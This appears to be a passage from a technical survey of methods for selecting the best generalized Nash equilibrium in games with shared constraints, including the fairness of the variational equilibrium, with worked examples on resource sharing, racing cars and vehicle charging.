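One way to search the full set is to solve a family of VIs with different parameters and compare the solutions. Rosen's weights can serve as the parameters. Nabetani, Tseng and Fukushima (2011), in *Parametrized Variational Inequality Approaches to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems with Shared Constraints*, consider the case of a single shared constraint. They show that if the constraint binds at a GNE and every player's multiplier is positive, the GNE is a normalised equilibrium for some positive weights. The weights r_i = 1/λ_i work because they make every product r_iλ_i equal 1. The operator can then minimise φ over the N − 1 ratios between the weights.

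The point (1/2, 1/2) fails this test because player 2's multiplier is zero. By the earlier formula for α, the normalised equilibrium for the weights (r1, r2) has φ = (r1/(r1 + r2))². This is 0.01 for the weights (1, 9) and 0.0001 for (1, 99), and it approaches zero as r1/r2 does. No positive weights give exactly zero, so the search has no optimal solution, although the operator can bring φ as close to zero as they like.

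In other games, no choice of weights gives an equilibrium close to the best GNE. Suppose player 1 still has the cost (x1 − 1)², but player 2 wants exactly what player 1 leaves and has the cost (x1 + x2 − 1)². Every split (α, 1 − α) with α ≤ 1 is then a GNE, including (1/2, 1/2). Player 2's cost is zero at all of them, so its multiplier is zero too. Rosen's condition therefore requires player 1's multiplier to be zero, and the only normalised equilibrium for any weights is (1, 0), where φ = 1, even though the game is strongly monotone. Hall and colleagues warn that whether normalised equilibria can approximate the best GNE depends on the problem.

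The technical report of 2008 in which Nabetani and colleagues first presented their work proposes two kinds of parametrised VI, one price-directed and the other resource-directed. The price-directed kind adds a surcharge γ_i ≥ 0 for the use of the shared resource to each player's gradient. In the original resource game, a surcharge on player 1 alone gives the VI of

F(x) = (2(x1 − 1) + γ1, 2(x2 − 1/2)) over x1 + x2 ≤ 1.

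As γ1 rises from 0 to 1, the solution moves from (3/4, 1/4) to (1/2, 1/2), and it reaches the best equilibrium exactly. When γ1 exceeds 1, player 1 leaves part of the resource idle. The solution is then no longer a GNE, because player 1 would take more without the surcharge. One therefore has to check that the constraint binds wherever a surcharge is positive, and discard the solution if it doesn't. Every GNE that satisfies the KKT conditions passes this check when each player's surcharge equals that player's multiplier.

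The resource-directed kind gives each player a quota. With quotas of 1/2 each, both players use their full quota, and the result is again (1/2, 1/2). With quotas of 0.3 and 0.7, player 2 uses only 0.5, so a fifth of the resource goes unused and the result is not a GNE.

Later work used such families to describe whole sets of equilibria. *On describing the solution sets of generalized Nash games with shared constraints* (Cojocaru, Wild and Small, 2018) presents a computational method for this. *A parametrized variational inequality approach to track the solution set* (Migot and Cojocaru, 2020) extends the approach to games whose constraints are not shared, by approximating those constraints with a shared "umbrella" constraint.

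### A separate factor for each constraint

Rosen's weights reach fewer GNEs when there are several shared constraints, because each player has only one weight for all of them. Suppose the two players share two resources and have the same costs as before for each. At one GNE, they split the first resource (0.6, 0.4) and the second (0.9, 0.1). Player 1's multiplier is four times player 2's for the first resource and a quarter of player 2's for the second, so no pair of weights can make weight times multiplier equal across the players for both resources.

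Pustilnik and Borrelli (2025), in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints*, write player i's multiplier for constraint k as a_i,k σ_k, where σ_k is common to all players and a_i,k is a positive factor specific to that player and constraint. For fixed factors, the KKT conditions form a mixed complementarity problem, a system in which each variable is either at a bound or satisfies its equation. Standard solvers such as PATH can handle these problems. An outer optimisation then chooses the factors that minimise φ.

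Their main example is a race between three cars on a two-lane track. Car 1 has a lane to itself and starts at position 0. In the other lane, car 2 starts at 0.5 and car 3 at 0.75, and the shared constraint prevents car 2 from passing car 3. Each car chooses a speed v for one second, at a cost of v²/2. Cars 1 and 2 each want to finish as far as possible ahead of the other, and car 3 wants car 1 to beat car 2.

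Car 1 always finishes at 1. Cars 2 and 3 finish level, and any position from 0.75 to 1.5 gives a GNE. At the v-GNE they finish at 1.125, and car 2 beats car 1 because car 3 drives forward and makes room for it. This is the opposite of car 3's objective, but car 3 cannot slow down alone without violating the constraint. The sum of the three costs is about 0.89 at the v-GNE. It is lowest, at about 0.28, when car 3 stays at 0.75 and blocks car 2. Pustilnik and Borrelli select this equilibrium. Car 3's multiplier is zero there, so positive factors can approach this equilibrium but not reach it.

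They also apply the method to the two-player resource game and report that (1/2, 1/2) minimises the sum of the costs. This is an algebraic error, since the total cost at the v-GNE is half that at (1/2, 1/2).

In a more realistic test, two identical model cars steer and accelerate while keeping a safe distance apart. A full search would need a factor for every moment at which they might collide, so Pustilnik and Borrelli use the same factor α for all of them. On a straight track, the trajectories change smoothly with α, from car 1 driving straight on while car 2 gives way to the reverse. On a curve, the solution jumps at α ≈ 10, where the car that cuts the corner changes. The sum of the costs is lowest near this jump, so a gradient-based optimiser could easily fail there.

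Pustilnik and Borrelli state that every value of α gives a valid GNE, but their theorem assumes convex constraints. The minimum-distance constraint is not convex, so some of the computed trajectories might satisfy the KKT conditions without being equilibria. A companion paper, *Non-Normalized Solutions of Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Autonomous Racing* (Pustilnik, Loquercio and Borrelli, 2025), applies the method to further racing scenarios.

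### An inequality for every alternative

The semi-infinite models that Beck and Stein published in 2024 need no weights or factors. They write the definition of equilibrium directly into the selection problem, with one inequality for each alternative a player could choose. For the resource game this gives

min (x1 − x2)² subject to x1 + x2 ≤ 1,

(x1 − 1)² ≤ (y1 − 1)² for every y1 ≤ 1 − x2,

(x2 − 1/2)² ≤ (y2 − 1/2)² for every y2 ≤ 1 − x1.

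The feasible points are exactly the GNEs, including those with zero multipliers, so (1/2, 1/2) is the solution.

Like the other formulations that Beck and Stein compare, this one violates the Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition at every feasible point. Player 1's current decision is always one of its available alternatives, and for y1 = x1 the inequality becomes (x1 − 1)² ≤ (x1 − 1)². This always holds with equality, so no small change in the players' decisions can make it strict.

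Shared constraints also cause difficulty for algorithms that add violated inequalities one at a time, because each player's alternatives change with x. At x2 = 0, for instance, player 1 could choose y1 = 1, which gives the inequality (x1 − 1)² ≤ 0 and forces x1 to be 1. If the algorithm kept this inequality, it would wrongly exclude (1/2, 1/2), where player 2's use makes y1 = 1 impossible. Beck and Stein's cutting algorithm covers ordinary Nash games with linear constraints, in which each player's alternatives are fixed. They tested it on a game in which each investor chooses a portfolio.

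### Solving quadratic games region by region

If the costs are quadratic and the constraints linear, one can describe the whole set of GNEs explicitly. *Solving Multiparametric Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems and Explicit Game-Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (Hall and Bemporad, 2025) does this for a whole family of games at once. The games depend on parameters p, such as prices or capacity limits, that enter only the linear terms of the costs and the right-hand sides of the constraints. An operator can compute the resulting formulas in advance and look them up when the values of p become known.

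In the resource game, let the capacity be a parameter c, so the limit is x1 + x2 ≤ c. The method first finds each player's best response as a function of the rival's decision and c. This function is piecewise affine, which means it has a different linear formula, possibly with a constant, in each of several regions.

- Player 1 chooses 1 if x2 ≤ c − 1, and c − x2 otherwise.
- Player 2 chooses 1/2 if x1 ≤ c − 1/2, and c − x1 otherwise.

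The method then takes one formula for each player, solves the resulting linear equations, and checks that the solution lies in the regions where the formulas apply.

| Player 1's formula | Player 2's formula | Solutions | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | (1, 1/2) | c ≥ 3/2 |
| c − x2 | 1/2 | (c − 1/2, 1/2) | c ≤ 3/2 |
| 1 | c − x1 | (1, c − 1) | c ≤ 3/2 |
| c − x2 | c − x1 | (c/2 + y, c/2 − y), with (c − 1)/2 ≤ y ≤ 1 − c/2 | c ≤ 3/2 |

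In the first three rows, the matrix of the equations has full rank, so each c has one solution. In the last row, both equations reduce to x1 + x2 = c, so the matrix is rank-deficient and the solutions form a segment along which y is free. In larger games, a singular value decomposition of the matrix finds the directions in which the players can move without violating the equations.

The operator now selects an equilibrium by minimising φ over y. Since x1 − x2 = 2y, this criterion is φ = 4y², so the best y is the one closest to zero within its limits.

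| Capacity | Best GNE | φ at the best GNE | φ at the v-GNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 ≤ c ≤ 1 | (c/2, c/2) | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 ≤ c ≤ 3/2 | (c − 1/2, 1/2) | (c − 1)² | 1/4 |
| c ≥ 3/2 | (1, 1/2) | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Selection matters most when the resource is scarce. From c = 3/2 upwards there is enough for both players, and only one equilibrium remains.

Hall and Bemporad offer three ways to choose y. The operator can minimise the Euclidean norm of x, minimise a welfare criterion such as the sum of the costs, or require equal multipliers. They illustrate the choice with a game from Rosen's paper. For one setting of its parameters, two players choose non-negative numbers with x1 + x2 ≥ 1, and their costs are x1²/2 − x1x2 and x2² + x1x2. The GNEs form the segment from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 0), and each rule selects a different point on it:

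| Rule | Equilibrium | Cost to player 1 | Cost to player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest norm | (1/2, 1/2) | −1/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Smallest total cost | (2/3, 1/3) | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Equal multipliers | (1, 0) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The v-GNE costs the players 50% more in total than the best GNE.

The formulas stay piecewise affine only if φ is linear, convex quadratic or similarly simple. For other criteria, including several fairness metrics, Hall and colleagues compute the regions in advance and do the final minimisation once p is known.

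Regions from different combinations can also overlap, so that several formulas give equilibria for the same p. Finding the best equilibrium requires comparing φ across all of them, as Hall and colleagues do. To control a system in real time, Hall and Bemporad use the first region that contains p, which always gives an equilibrium but not necessarily the best one.

### How the number of combinations grows

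If player i's best response has N_i regions, there are N_1 × N_2 × … × N_N combinations to check. With three regions per player, there are 27 combinations for three players, 59,049 for ten and about 3.5 billion for twenty. The number of regions can also grow quickly, since n_A constraints allow up to 2^n_A sets of binding constraints for each player. With ten constraints and ten players, the upper bound on the number of combinations is 2^100, about 10^30.

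Most combinations are empty. Hall and Bemporad also discard in advance any combination in which a shared constraint is active for one player and inactive for another. In the resource game, this removes the second and third rows of the table of combinations. It loses no equilibria, because the points in those rows are also the endpoints of the segment in the last row.

However, the rule can discard equilibria in other games. When player 2 wants exactly what player 1 leaves, the limit never raises player 2's cost, so a solver may classify the limit as inactive in all of player 2's regions. The rule then keeps only (1, 0) and discards the other GNEs, including the one that minimises (x1 − x2)². Hall and colleagues' later version avoids this by discarding only combinations whose region is empty.

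Hall and Bemporad tested the method on two controllers that push two masses connected by a spring. The controllers plan ten steps ahead and must keep the masses at least half a metre apart. The game has eight parameters. The method found seven regions in 6.7 seconds, four with a unique equilibrium and three with infinitely many. Selecting the equilibrium with the smallest norm split these into 19 regions and took 11.6 seconds in total.

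Hall and Bemporad also simulated two households that charge batteries under a joint limit on power from the grid. Each household would only have to share its current battery level, because the formulas replace the many rounds of messages that distributed algorithms need. Choosing the GNE with the lowest total cost instead of the v-GNE raised household 2's costs by more than 15% and lowered household 1's by less than 1%. They report that the total fell, which is possible only if household 1's costs were more than 15 times household 2's.

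Both tests have only two players. *Learning Approximate Solutions to Multiparametric Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2026) instead learns an approximation of the solution as a function of the parameters.

### Selection with binary variables

An operator who needs the best equilibrium for only one value of p does not have to list every region. Bemporad (2026), in *NashOpt*, describes an open-source Python library, first released in December 2025, that passes the problem to a mixed-integer solver. For each constraint A_k x ≤ b_k, it adds a binary variable δ_k and requires

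b_k − A_k x ≤ M(1 − δ_k) and 0 ≤ λ_i,k ≤ Mδ_k for every player i,

where M is a large number. If δ_k = 1, the constraint must bind and the multipliers can be positive. If δ_k = 0, the multipliers must be zero. (Bemporad prints the left-hand side of the slack condition with the opposite sign, which would leave it without effect.) The remaining KKT conditions of a quadratic game with linear constraints are linear, so a solver can minimise a piecewise affine or convex quadratic φ over all the GNEs and prove that the result is the best.

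Each player's cost only needs to be convex in that player's own decision, so the game does not have to be monotone. Zero multipliers are also allowed. In the resource game, δ = 1 allows the whole segment, and minimising (x1 − x2)² over it gives (1/2, 1/2).

However, M must be large enough. Player 1's multiplier at (1/2, 1/2) is 1, so any M below 1 excludes this equilibrium. With M = 1/2, only (3/4, 1/4) remains, and the solver would report it as optimal. A very large M is safer in theory but can cause numerical errors.

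With m constraints, the binary variables have at most 2^m combinations, and solvers can usually rule out most of them without checking each one. Still, no solver can run in polynomial time on every game in this class unless P = NP, because the class includes Conitzer and Sandholm's hard games, which have bilinear costs and linear constraints.

In one of Bemporad's examples, three players control two variables each and share four constraints. The library found equilibria for three sets of binding constraints, each in about 5 to 10 milliseconds. At one equilibrium, players 2 and 3 get exactly what they want, while player 1, who would prefer (0, 0), has to move to about (11.06, 2.76) to satisfy a shared constraint. At another, player 1 stays at (0, 0) and the others adjust.

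The largest selection test had ten players with ten variables each, 50 shared inequalities and five adjustable parameters. Recovering a known equilibrium by minimising the distance to it took 0.04 seconds with a piecewise affine distance and 0.07 seconds with a quadratic one. But the solver could stop as soon as it reached the target, because the smallest possible distance is zero. With most selection functions, it would also have to prove that no better equilibrium exists, which is often the slow part.

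In a separate test with five players and up to 300 shared constraints, Bemporad measured the time to find any GNE. As constraints were added, the mixed-integer method slowed down more than an iterative method for v-GNEs, because each constraint requires another binary variable.

For non-linear games, the library minimises

φ(x) + (ρ/2)‖R‖²,

where R contains the KKT equations, written with the Fischer–Burmeister function, and ρ is a large penalty. It can then use the result as the starting point for solving R = 0 alone. This second step improves the accuracy of the equilibrium but ignores φ. The library does not check the conditions under which a solution of the KKT system is a GNE, although the user can check afterwards by computing each player's best response.

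Bemporad tried this approach on a pricing game in which a leader sets prices for eight players who share one capacity limit. A run took about a second, but different starting points led to different equilibria with different losses for the leader.

### Several non-linear constraints

Quadratic games with linear constraints are manageable because the KKT conditions become linear once one knows which constraints bind. With non-linear constraints, the conditions contain products of multipliers and functions of the decisions, and the equilibria can form curved surfaces.

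Even one non-linear constraint can make a local search stop at an equilibrium that is not the best one. Suppose two players have the costs (x1 − 1)² and (x2 − 1)² and share the constraint x1² + x2² ≤ 1. The GNEs form the quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). If the operator minimises φ = x1 + 1.1·x2, the best equilibrium is (1, 0), where φ = 1. But φ is 1.1 at (0, 1) and higher at every other GNE nearby, so a local search that starts close to (0, 1) stops there.

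The KKT conditions also fail at both ends. At (1, 0), player 2 could lower its cost by increasing x2, but its only feasible choice is zero. The constraint's derivative with respect to x2 is zero there, so no finite multiplier can balance the derivative of player 2's cost. As the players approach (1, 0) along the circle, player 2's multiplier grows without limit, so any fixed M would exclude the best equilibrium. Beck and Stein point out that Slater's condition always fails for a player whose feasible set can be made empty by an arbitrarily small change in the other players' choices, as player 2's can here.

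With a single constraint, the operator can search over the weights. Several constraints make this search much larger. For ten players who share three binding limits, Pustilnik and Borrelli's method needs 27 independent factors. The complementarity problem for given factors is also generally not monotone, even if the game is, so a solver may fail to find a solution. Surcharges preserve monotonicity if every constraint is a sum of convex functions of the individual players' decisions. Each VI is then tractable, but finding the best surcharges is still a nonconvex problem.

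Hall and colleagues describe selection with several shared constraints as an open problem for games that are not linear-quadratic. *Optimization problems with nonconvex multiobjective generalized Nash equilibrium problem constraints* derives conditions that an optimal solution must satisfy in a more general setting, where each player has several objectives, but these conditions do not provide a way to find the solution. In practice, an operator with several non-linear limits can compute many equilibria from different starting points and keep the best. This may work well, but it does not bound how much better an undiscovered equilibrium could be.

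## Who sets the objective, and whether equal prices are fair (1991 to 2026)

An operator must choose a selection function φ before looking for the best equilibrium. Many engineers avoid that choice by computing the v-GNE, which needs no φ, and then call the result fair. In *The Limits of “Fairness” of the Variational Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, Hall, Dörfler and colleagues (2025) list work on autonomous driving, railway track pricing, energy trading, supply chains and traffic routing that justifies the v-GNE this way. They argue that equal prices are fair only under an assumption that engineers rarely state or check.

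### The case for equal prices

At a v-GNE, all players have the same shadow price for the shared resource. Hall and colleagues trace the argument that equal prices are fair to Harker's 1991 paper and to later work by Kulkarni and Shanbhag. Unequal prices look unfair when the players are anonymous, because a planner who cannot tell two users apart has no grounds for charging one more. A single price is also practical because a grid operator can post one tariff without knowing who will respond to it.

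Trade gives another reason to favour equal prices. At the equilibrium (1/2, 1/2) of the two-player resource game, the multipliers are 1 and 0. If costs are sums of money, player 1 would pay almost 1 per unit for a little more of the resource, and player 2 would lose almost nothing by selling it. Both gain from trading until they reach (3/4, 1/4), where their multipliers are equal. The v-GNE is therefore stable even if the players can trade, which partly supports Facchinei and Kanzow's phrase "more socially stable". The argument requires that neither player's cost depend on the other's decision, as in this game.

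Kulkarni and Shanbhag (2012), in *On the variational equilibrium as a refinement of the generalized Nash equilibrium*, supported the v-GNE in a different way. They call it a refinement of the GNE if a v-GNE exists whenever a GNE does. Some games have a GNE but no v-GNE. For example, suppose two players have the costs −x1 and −2x2 and share the limit x1 + x2 ≤ 1, with no lower bounds on their decisions. Each player can always lower their cost by increasing their decision if the limit allows it, so every point on the line x1 + x2 = 1 is a GNE. But the players' multipliers are 1 and 2 at all of these points, and a v-GNE requires equal multipliers, so the game has no v-GNE.

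Their theory compares two functions, one whose zeros are the GNEs and one whose zeros are the v-GNEs. It uses the Brouwer degree, a whole number that describes a continuous function on a bounded region. In the simplest case, the degree is the number of zeros in the region where the determinant of the Jacobian is positive, minus the number where it is negative. The function x² − 1 has degree 0 between −2 and 2 because its two zeros cancel. A non-zero degree guarantees at least one zero in the region.

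Kulkarni and Shanbhag show that the two functions have the same degree. If that degree is non-zero, the region contains a v-GNE as well as a GNE. They use this equality to derive sufficient conditions for the v-GNE to be a refinement, and prove that in certain games these conditions are also necessary. The degree is defined only if the region's boundary contains no zeros. In the example above, the GNEs form an endless line that crosses the boundary of every bounded region it enters, so the method gives no v-GNE there.

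The theorem matters most when the common feasible set is unbounded, because a v-GNE always exists if the set is bounded and the pseudogradient is continuous. The theorem also concerns only existence, so a v-GNE can be a refinement in this sense and still be worse than other GNEs for the players or the system.

In an earlier conference paper, Kulkarni and Shanbhag (2009) also questioned whether the GNE is appropriate when an outside authority imposes the limit. They proposed the constrained Nash equilibrium, which is an equilibrium of the game without the limit that also satisfies the limit. This concept avoids the question of equal prices because every player's price is zero, but it does not help when the resource is scarce. In the resource game, the only candidate is (1, 1/2), which uses one and a half units and so exceeds the limit.

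### Changing the units of one player's cost

Hall and colleagues examine the fairness claim using social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual interests into a collective decision. A planner first decides which comparisons between players' costs are meaningful. Each choice corresponds to a set of changes to the cost functions that should not affect the outcome. In the table, a and every a_i are positive, and b and every b_i can be any number.

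| Level of comparability | Changes that should not matter | Meaningful comparisons between players |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinal non-comparability | θ_i becomes a_i θ_i + b_i | None |
| Cardinal unit comparability | θ_i becomes a θ_i + b_i | Changes in cost |
| Cardinal full comparability | θ_i becomes a θ_i + b | Changes in cost and levels of cost |

If one driver's objective is measured in euros and another's in minutes of delay, the planner cannot compare them at all without an exchange rate. If both are in euros but start from different baselines, the planner can compare how much each driver would gain from an extra unit of charge, but cannot tell who is worse off.

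The set of GNEs requires no comparability at all. To prove this, suppose x is a GNE with multipliers λ_i, so that

∇_i θ_i(x) + ∇_i g_i(x) λ_i = 0, λ_i ≥ 0, g_i(x) ≤ 0, and λ_i,k g_i,k(x) = 0 for each constraint k.

Multiply the equation by a_i. The constant b_i has no gradient, so the result is

∇_i (a_i θ_i + b_i)(x) + ∇_i g_i(x)(a_i λ_i) = 0.

The new multipliers a_i λ_i are non-negative and are zero exactly where the old ones were, so the same x satisfies the KKT conditions of the changed game. Dividing by a_i reverses the argument, so the two games have the same GNEs. In their 2026 chapter, Hall and colleagues add that any strictly increasing transformation of a player's cost leaves the GNEs unchanged, because the definition of a GNE compares each player's cost only with the costs of that player's own alternatives. The KKT proof does not cover all such transformations, because some make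 a convex cost non-convex, as the logarithm does to x² + 1.

At a v-GNE x, all players have the same multipliers λ. If every player's cost is multiplied by the same factor a, the multipliers all become aλ, so they remain equal and x is still a v-GNE. If the factors differ, player i's multipliers become a_i λ. If a shared constraint has a positive multiplier and each player's KKT conditions determine the multipliers at x uniquely, the new multipliers are unequal and x is no longer a v-GNE. This is why doubling player 2's cost moved the v-GNE of the resource game from (3/4, 1/4) to (2/3, 1/3).

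The v-GNE therefore assumes at least unit comparability. According to Hall and colleagues, a planner who calls it fair has to check that players cannot profit by misreporting their costs, that the model's cost functions are flexible enough to represent the real ones, and that there is enough information to set the relative scales of the players' costs. Anonymity makes the last check harder, because a planner who cannot tell the players apart can hardly know how to scale their costs.

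### Two cars and one unit of charge

The vehicle-charging game shows how large the effect can be. Each of two identical cars wants one unit of charge, and together they can have only one. The following costs reproduce the published results:

θ_i = (1 − x_i)² + 0.2·x_i(x1 + x2).

The first term is the penalty for a battery that is not full, and the second is the electricity bill. When the cars use the whole unit, car i's multiplier is

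λ_i = 1.8 − 2.2x_i.

Player i's multiplier is non-negative as long as x_i is at most 0.818, so the GNEs run from (0.182, 0.818) to (0.818, 0.182). The multipliers are equal at (0.5, 0.5).

Tripling the first car's cost also triples that car's multiplier, but the multiplier is still non-negative for the same values of x1, so the GNEs do not change. The v-GNE condition becomes 3(1.8 − 2.2x1) = 1.8 − 2.2x2, which together with x1 + x2 = 1 gives about (0.659, 0.341).

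Whether this shift is fair depends on why the cost tripled, which the equations don't take into account. If the first driver needs to reach a hospital, a larger share seems reasonable. If the driver is merely rich and would pay three times as much for the same convenience, opinions will differ. If the driver exaggerated, their true cost falls from 0.35 to 0.25 while the other driver's rises from 0.35 to 0.50.

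Hall and colleagues also test three cars under three changes. First, they multiply the costs by 1, 2 and 3, which could reflect how far each car travels on a unit of charge, and ask whether less efficient cars should get more power. Second, they let two of the cars arrive partly charged, which gives the car with the empty battery a much larger share. Third, they give one car a quadratic cost, one a mainly logarithmic cost and one an exponential cost. All three changes move the v-GNE, but only the first simply rescales the costs. The others change how much charge the cars need or how urgently they need it. A car's initial charge affects its best responses and can therefore change the set of GNEs as well, so sensitivity to it is not a defect specific to the v-GNE.

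### Three criteria and what they assume

As an alternative, Hall and colleagues propose the fair GNE, which minimises an explicit fairness measure over all the GNEs. This is the selection problem with the fairness measure as φ. They compare three measures in detail:

- The total cost, Σθ_i, requires unit comparability. Adding a different constant to each player's cost does not affect which equilibrium has the lowest total, but rescaling one player's cost does.
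- The cost of the worst-off player, max θ_i, requires full comparability, because the planner has to know who is worst off.
- The Nash bargaining criterion maximises the product of the players' savings relative to a benchmark x̄, that is, the product of the terms θ_i(x̄) − θ_i(x). It requires no comparability. Adding a constant to a player's cost cancels out of the difference, and tripling the cost triples the product at every equilibrium, so the maximum stays where it is.

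For the two identical cars, with no charging as the benchmark, the criteria agree until the first car's cost triples:

| Selection rule | Original costs | First car's cost tripled |
|---|---|---|
| v-GNE | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.659, 0.341) |
| Lowest total cost | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.700, 0.300) |
| Lowest cost for the worst-off car | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.761, 0.239) |
| Nash bargaining | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

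The rule that protects the worst-off car gives the most to a driver who exaggerates their costs, which is a reason to use it only where the operator can verify those costs independently.

Nash bargaining resists exaggerated scales, but a driver can still raise their share by misreporting in other ways. If the first driver claims to want 1.2 units instead of 1, their share rises from 0.5 to about 0.52. The same claim would raise their share at the v-GNE to 0.59, so bargaining is less vulnerable here.

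The bargaining criterion also requires a judgement about the benchmark. In the resource game, it selects about (0.61, 0.39) when the benchmark is (0, 0). If player 1 already holds half a unit, the benchmark is (1/2, 0) and the criterion selects (3/4, 1/4). Whoever chooses the benchmark therefore influences the result, even though the units of measurement no longer matter. The 2026 chapter by Hall and colleagues restricts the search to equilibria where nobody is worse off than at the benchmark. Without this restriction, two losses could multiply to give a positive product.

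The chapter also lists Jain's index, a measure of equality from telecommunications, which for N players is (Σθ_i)²/(N Σθ_i²). Its largest value is 1, when all costs are equal, so an operator who minimised it, as the chapter prescribes, would get the most unequal equilibrium. The chapter's formula for alpha fairness, a family of measures designed for benefits, also favours inequality when applied to costs. Contrary to the chapter's classification, Jain's index requires more than full comparability, because it is meaningful only if zero cost has a definite meaning. Costs of 3 and 5 score 0.94, which is more equal than the 0.90 for costs of 1 and 2, but adding 10 to every cost reverses the order.

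Hall and colleagues consider the worst-off criterion compelling where the information about costs is meaningful and trustworthy. They do not argue that an operator should always choose the criterion with the weakest assumptions, and none of this shows that it should. They object to adopting a criterion without acknowledging it. The proof is decisive on that point, because a rule whose outcome depends on the relative scale of the players' costs cannot be neutral between them. The v-GNE remains defensible where costs are in money and the operator accepts willingness to pay as a measure of need, as in an ordinary market.

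### When the v-GNE minimises total cost

If each player's cost depends only on its own decision, the pseudogradient is the gradient of the total cost, as in Kulkarni's efficiency result. The v-GNE then minimises total cost over all feasible decisions, so no other GNE has a lower total cost.

Congestion pricing breaks this link because each car's charging raises the price that the other car pays. Hall and colleagues illustrate this with two cars that want 1.2 and 0.8 units of charge. If one unit is available, the four rules give:

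| Selection rule | Charge | Cost to car 1 | Cost to car 2 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining | (0.554, 0.446) | 0.528 | 0.215 | 0.742 |
| v-GNE | (0.682, 0.318) | 0.405 | 0.296 | 0.701 |
| Lowest total cost | (0.700, 0.300) | 0.390 | 0.310 | 0.700 |
| Lowest cost for the worst-off car | (0.750, 0.250) | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.705 |

If the cars use the whole unit, their combined electricity bill is 0.2 however they divide it, so the total cost is lowest when both fall short of their targets by the same amount, at (0.7, 0.3). At the v-GNE, each car's choice reflects how drawing more power raises the price of all the power it already draws, but not how it raises the other car's bill. The effect on its own bill is larger for car 1, which draws more, so car 1 ends up with slightly less than 0.7.

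The difference in total cost is only about 0.1%, compared with 32% between the best and the worst GNE. When Hall and colleagues vary the capacity, the gap between the two allocations stays constant until the limit on what car 1 would voluntarily draw starts to bind, shortly before there is enough power for both cars. From a capacity of about 1.54 units, only one equilibrium remains, so all the rules select it.

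A v-GNE can be efficient even when costs are coupled. Kulkarni notes that the VI is equivalent to minimising the total cost if the pseudogradient is a positive multiple of the total cost's gradient. In the common-cost game, for example, the gradient of the total cost is twice the pseudogradient, so every v-GNE minimises the total cost.

### A second game instead of a planner

When a game has many v-GNEs, someone has to choose among them. Matsuo and colleagues object to leaving the choice to a central planner, because they doubt that any planner could write a φ that reflects every player's wishes without bias. They proposed instead, first in *Hierarchical Nash Equilibrium over Variational Equilibria via Fixed-point Set Expression* (2024), that each player i design a second cost function ψ_i. These functions define a second game, and the players look for an equilibrium of it among the v-GNEs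 of the first.

Let V be the set of v-GNEs of the original game, and let G(x) stack the gradients ∇_i ψ_i(x). The problem is to find x in V such that

G(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 for every y in V.

This is the definition of a v-GNE with V in place of the common feasible set. The two-level structure had a precedent in portfolio selection. *Addressing Hierarchical Jointly-Convex Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems with Nonsmooth Payoffs* (Lampariello, Sagratella and Sasso, 2023) studied games whose feasible set is the solution set of another Nash game, and computed variational equilibria with Tikhonov-like methods.

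The algorithm of Matsuo and colleagues applies the hybrid steepest descent method with G in place of ∇φ. For shared limits Ax ≤ b, each iteration takes an averaged forward–backward–forward step, and then each player moves its decision by −β_k times the gradient of its own ψ_i. The multipliers stay as they are in this last move. (The published pseudocode omits a term proportional to Ax from the trial multipliers. Without it, the multiplier of a limit that does not bind would change even at an equilibrium.)

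The step size of the forward–backward–forward part must be below 1/(ℓ + ‖A‖), where ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of the original pseudogradient, and the β_k must again tend to zero and sum to infinity. The distance from the players' decisions to the set of solutions then tends to zero if the iterates and the fixed points of the averaged step stay bounded. To avoid that assumption, the players can project each result onto a very large ball, with a radius of 10¹⁵ in the experiments. Any limit point strictly inside the ball solves the original problem.

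The original game must be monotone and G must be paramonotone, meaning that G is monotone and (G(x) − G(y))·(x − y) is zero only if G(x) = G(y). The gradient of a convex φ always satisfies this condition. The zero-sum game with costs x1x2 and −x1x2 does not, because the inner product is zero for every pair of points, even when G(x) ≠ G(y). The theorem therefore excludes some second games in which the players' interests are directly opposed.

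### Cycles

A second game can express goals that a single φ cannot. Suppose each player i must stay in a convex set K_i and wants to be as close as possible to the next player, where the last player's next player is the first. Player i's second cost is then ½‖x_i − x_{i+1}‖², and an equilibrium of this game is a cycle.

Suppose three players stand on a street. Player 1 can stand anywhere between 0 and 1, player 2 between 2 and 4, and player 3 between 5 and 6. Player 1 moves towards player 2 and stops at 1, player 2 moves towards player 3 and stops at 4, and player 3 moves towards player 1 and stops at 5. A planner who minimised the sum of the squared distances would put player 2 at 3, halfway between the others, although player 2 has no interest in being near player 1.

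With two players, the cycles are the pairs of points that minimise the distance between the two sets. Matsuo and colleagues cite a theorem that, with three or more players in two or more dimensions, no single function has the cycles as its minimisers for every choice of convex sets. For any particular sets, one could use the distance to the cycles as φ, but this would require already knowing the cycles.

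They tested the algorithm on six boxes in three-dimensional space with no point common to all of them. After 100,000 iterations the players' positions were close to a cycle. Projection onto a box is easy to compute, so they could check directly how far each player was from its best position.

Another test used a game in which six players share three resources with a limit of 120 units each. Matsuo and colleagues ran their algorithm and ordinary forward–backward–forward splitting from the same three random starting points. Both methods approached v-GNEs, but the players' second costs ended at different values from each start under the ordinary method and at the same values from all three under theirs. With the cycle costs, the ordinary method also left a gap between players 2 and 3 that did not match the other gaps.

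### What the second game leaves undecided

In the 2024 experiment, each player's second cost combined its distance from a personal target t_i with its distances from all the other players. That example does not need a second game, because G is then the gradient of a single convex function,

φ(x) = ½Σ‖x_i − t_i‖² + ½Σ‖x_i − x_j‖²,

where the second sum counts each pair of players once. Minimising this φ over the v-GNEs gives the same result. The cycle costs are the real evidence that the proposal extends earlier methods.

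Players also need second costs that differ from their original ones. If ψ_i = θ_i for every player, then G = F, and every v-GNE already satisfies F(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 for all y in V, so the second game excludes none of them. In the power-control example with equally strong signals, both transmitters would prefer separate channels to an even split, but the even split would still be an equilibrium of a second game based on their data rates.

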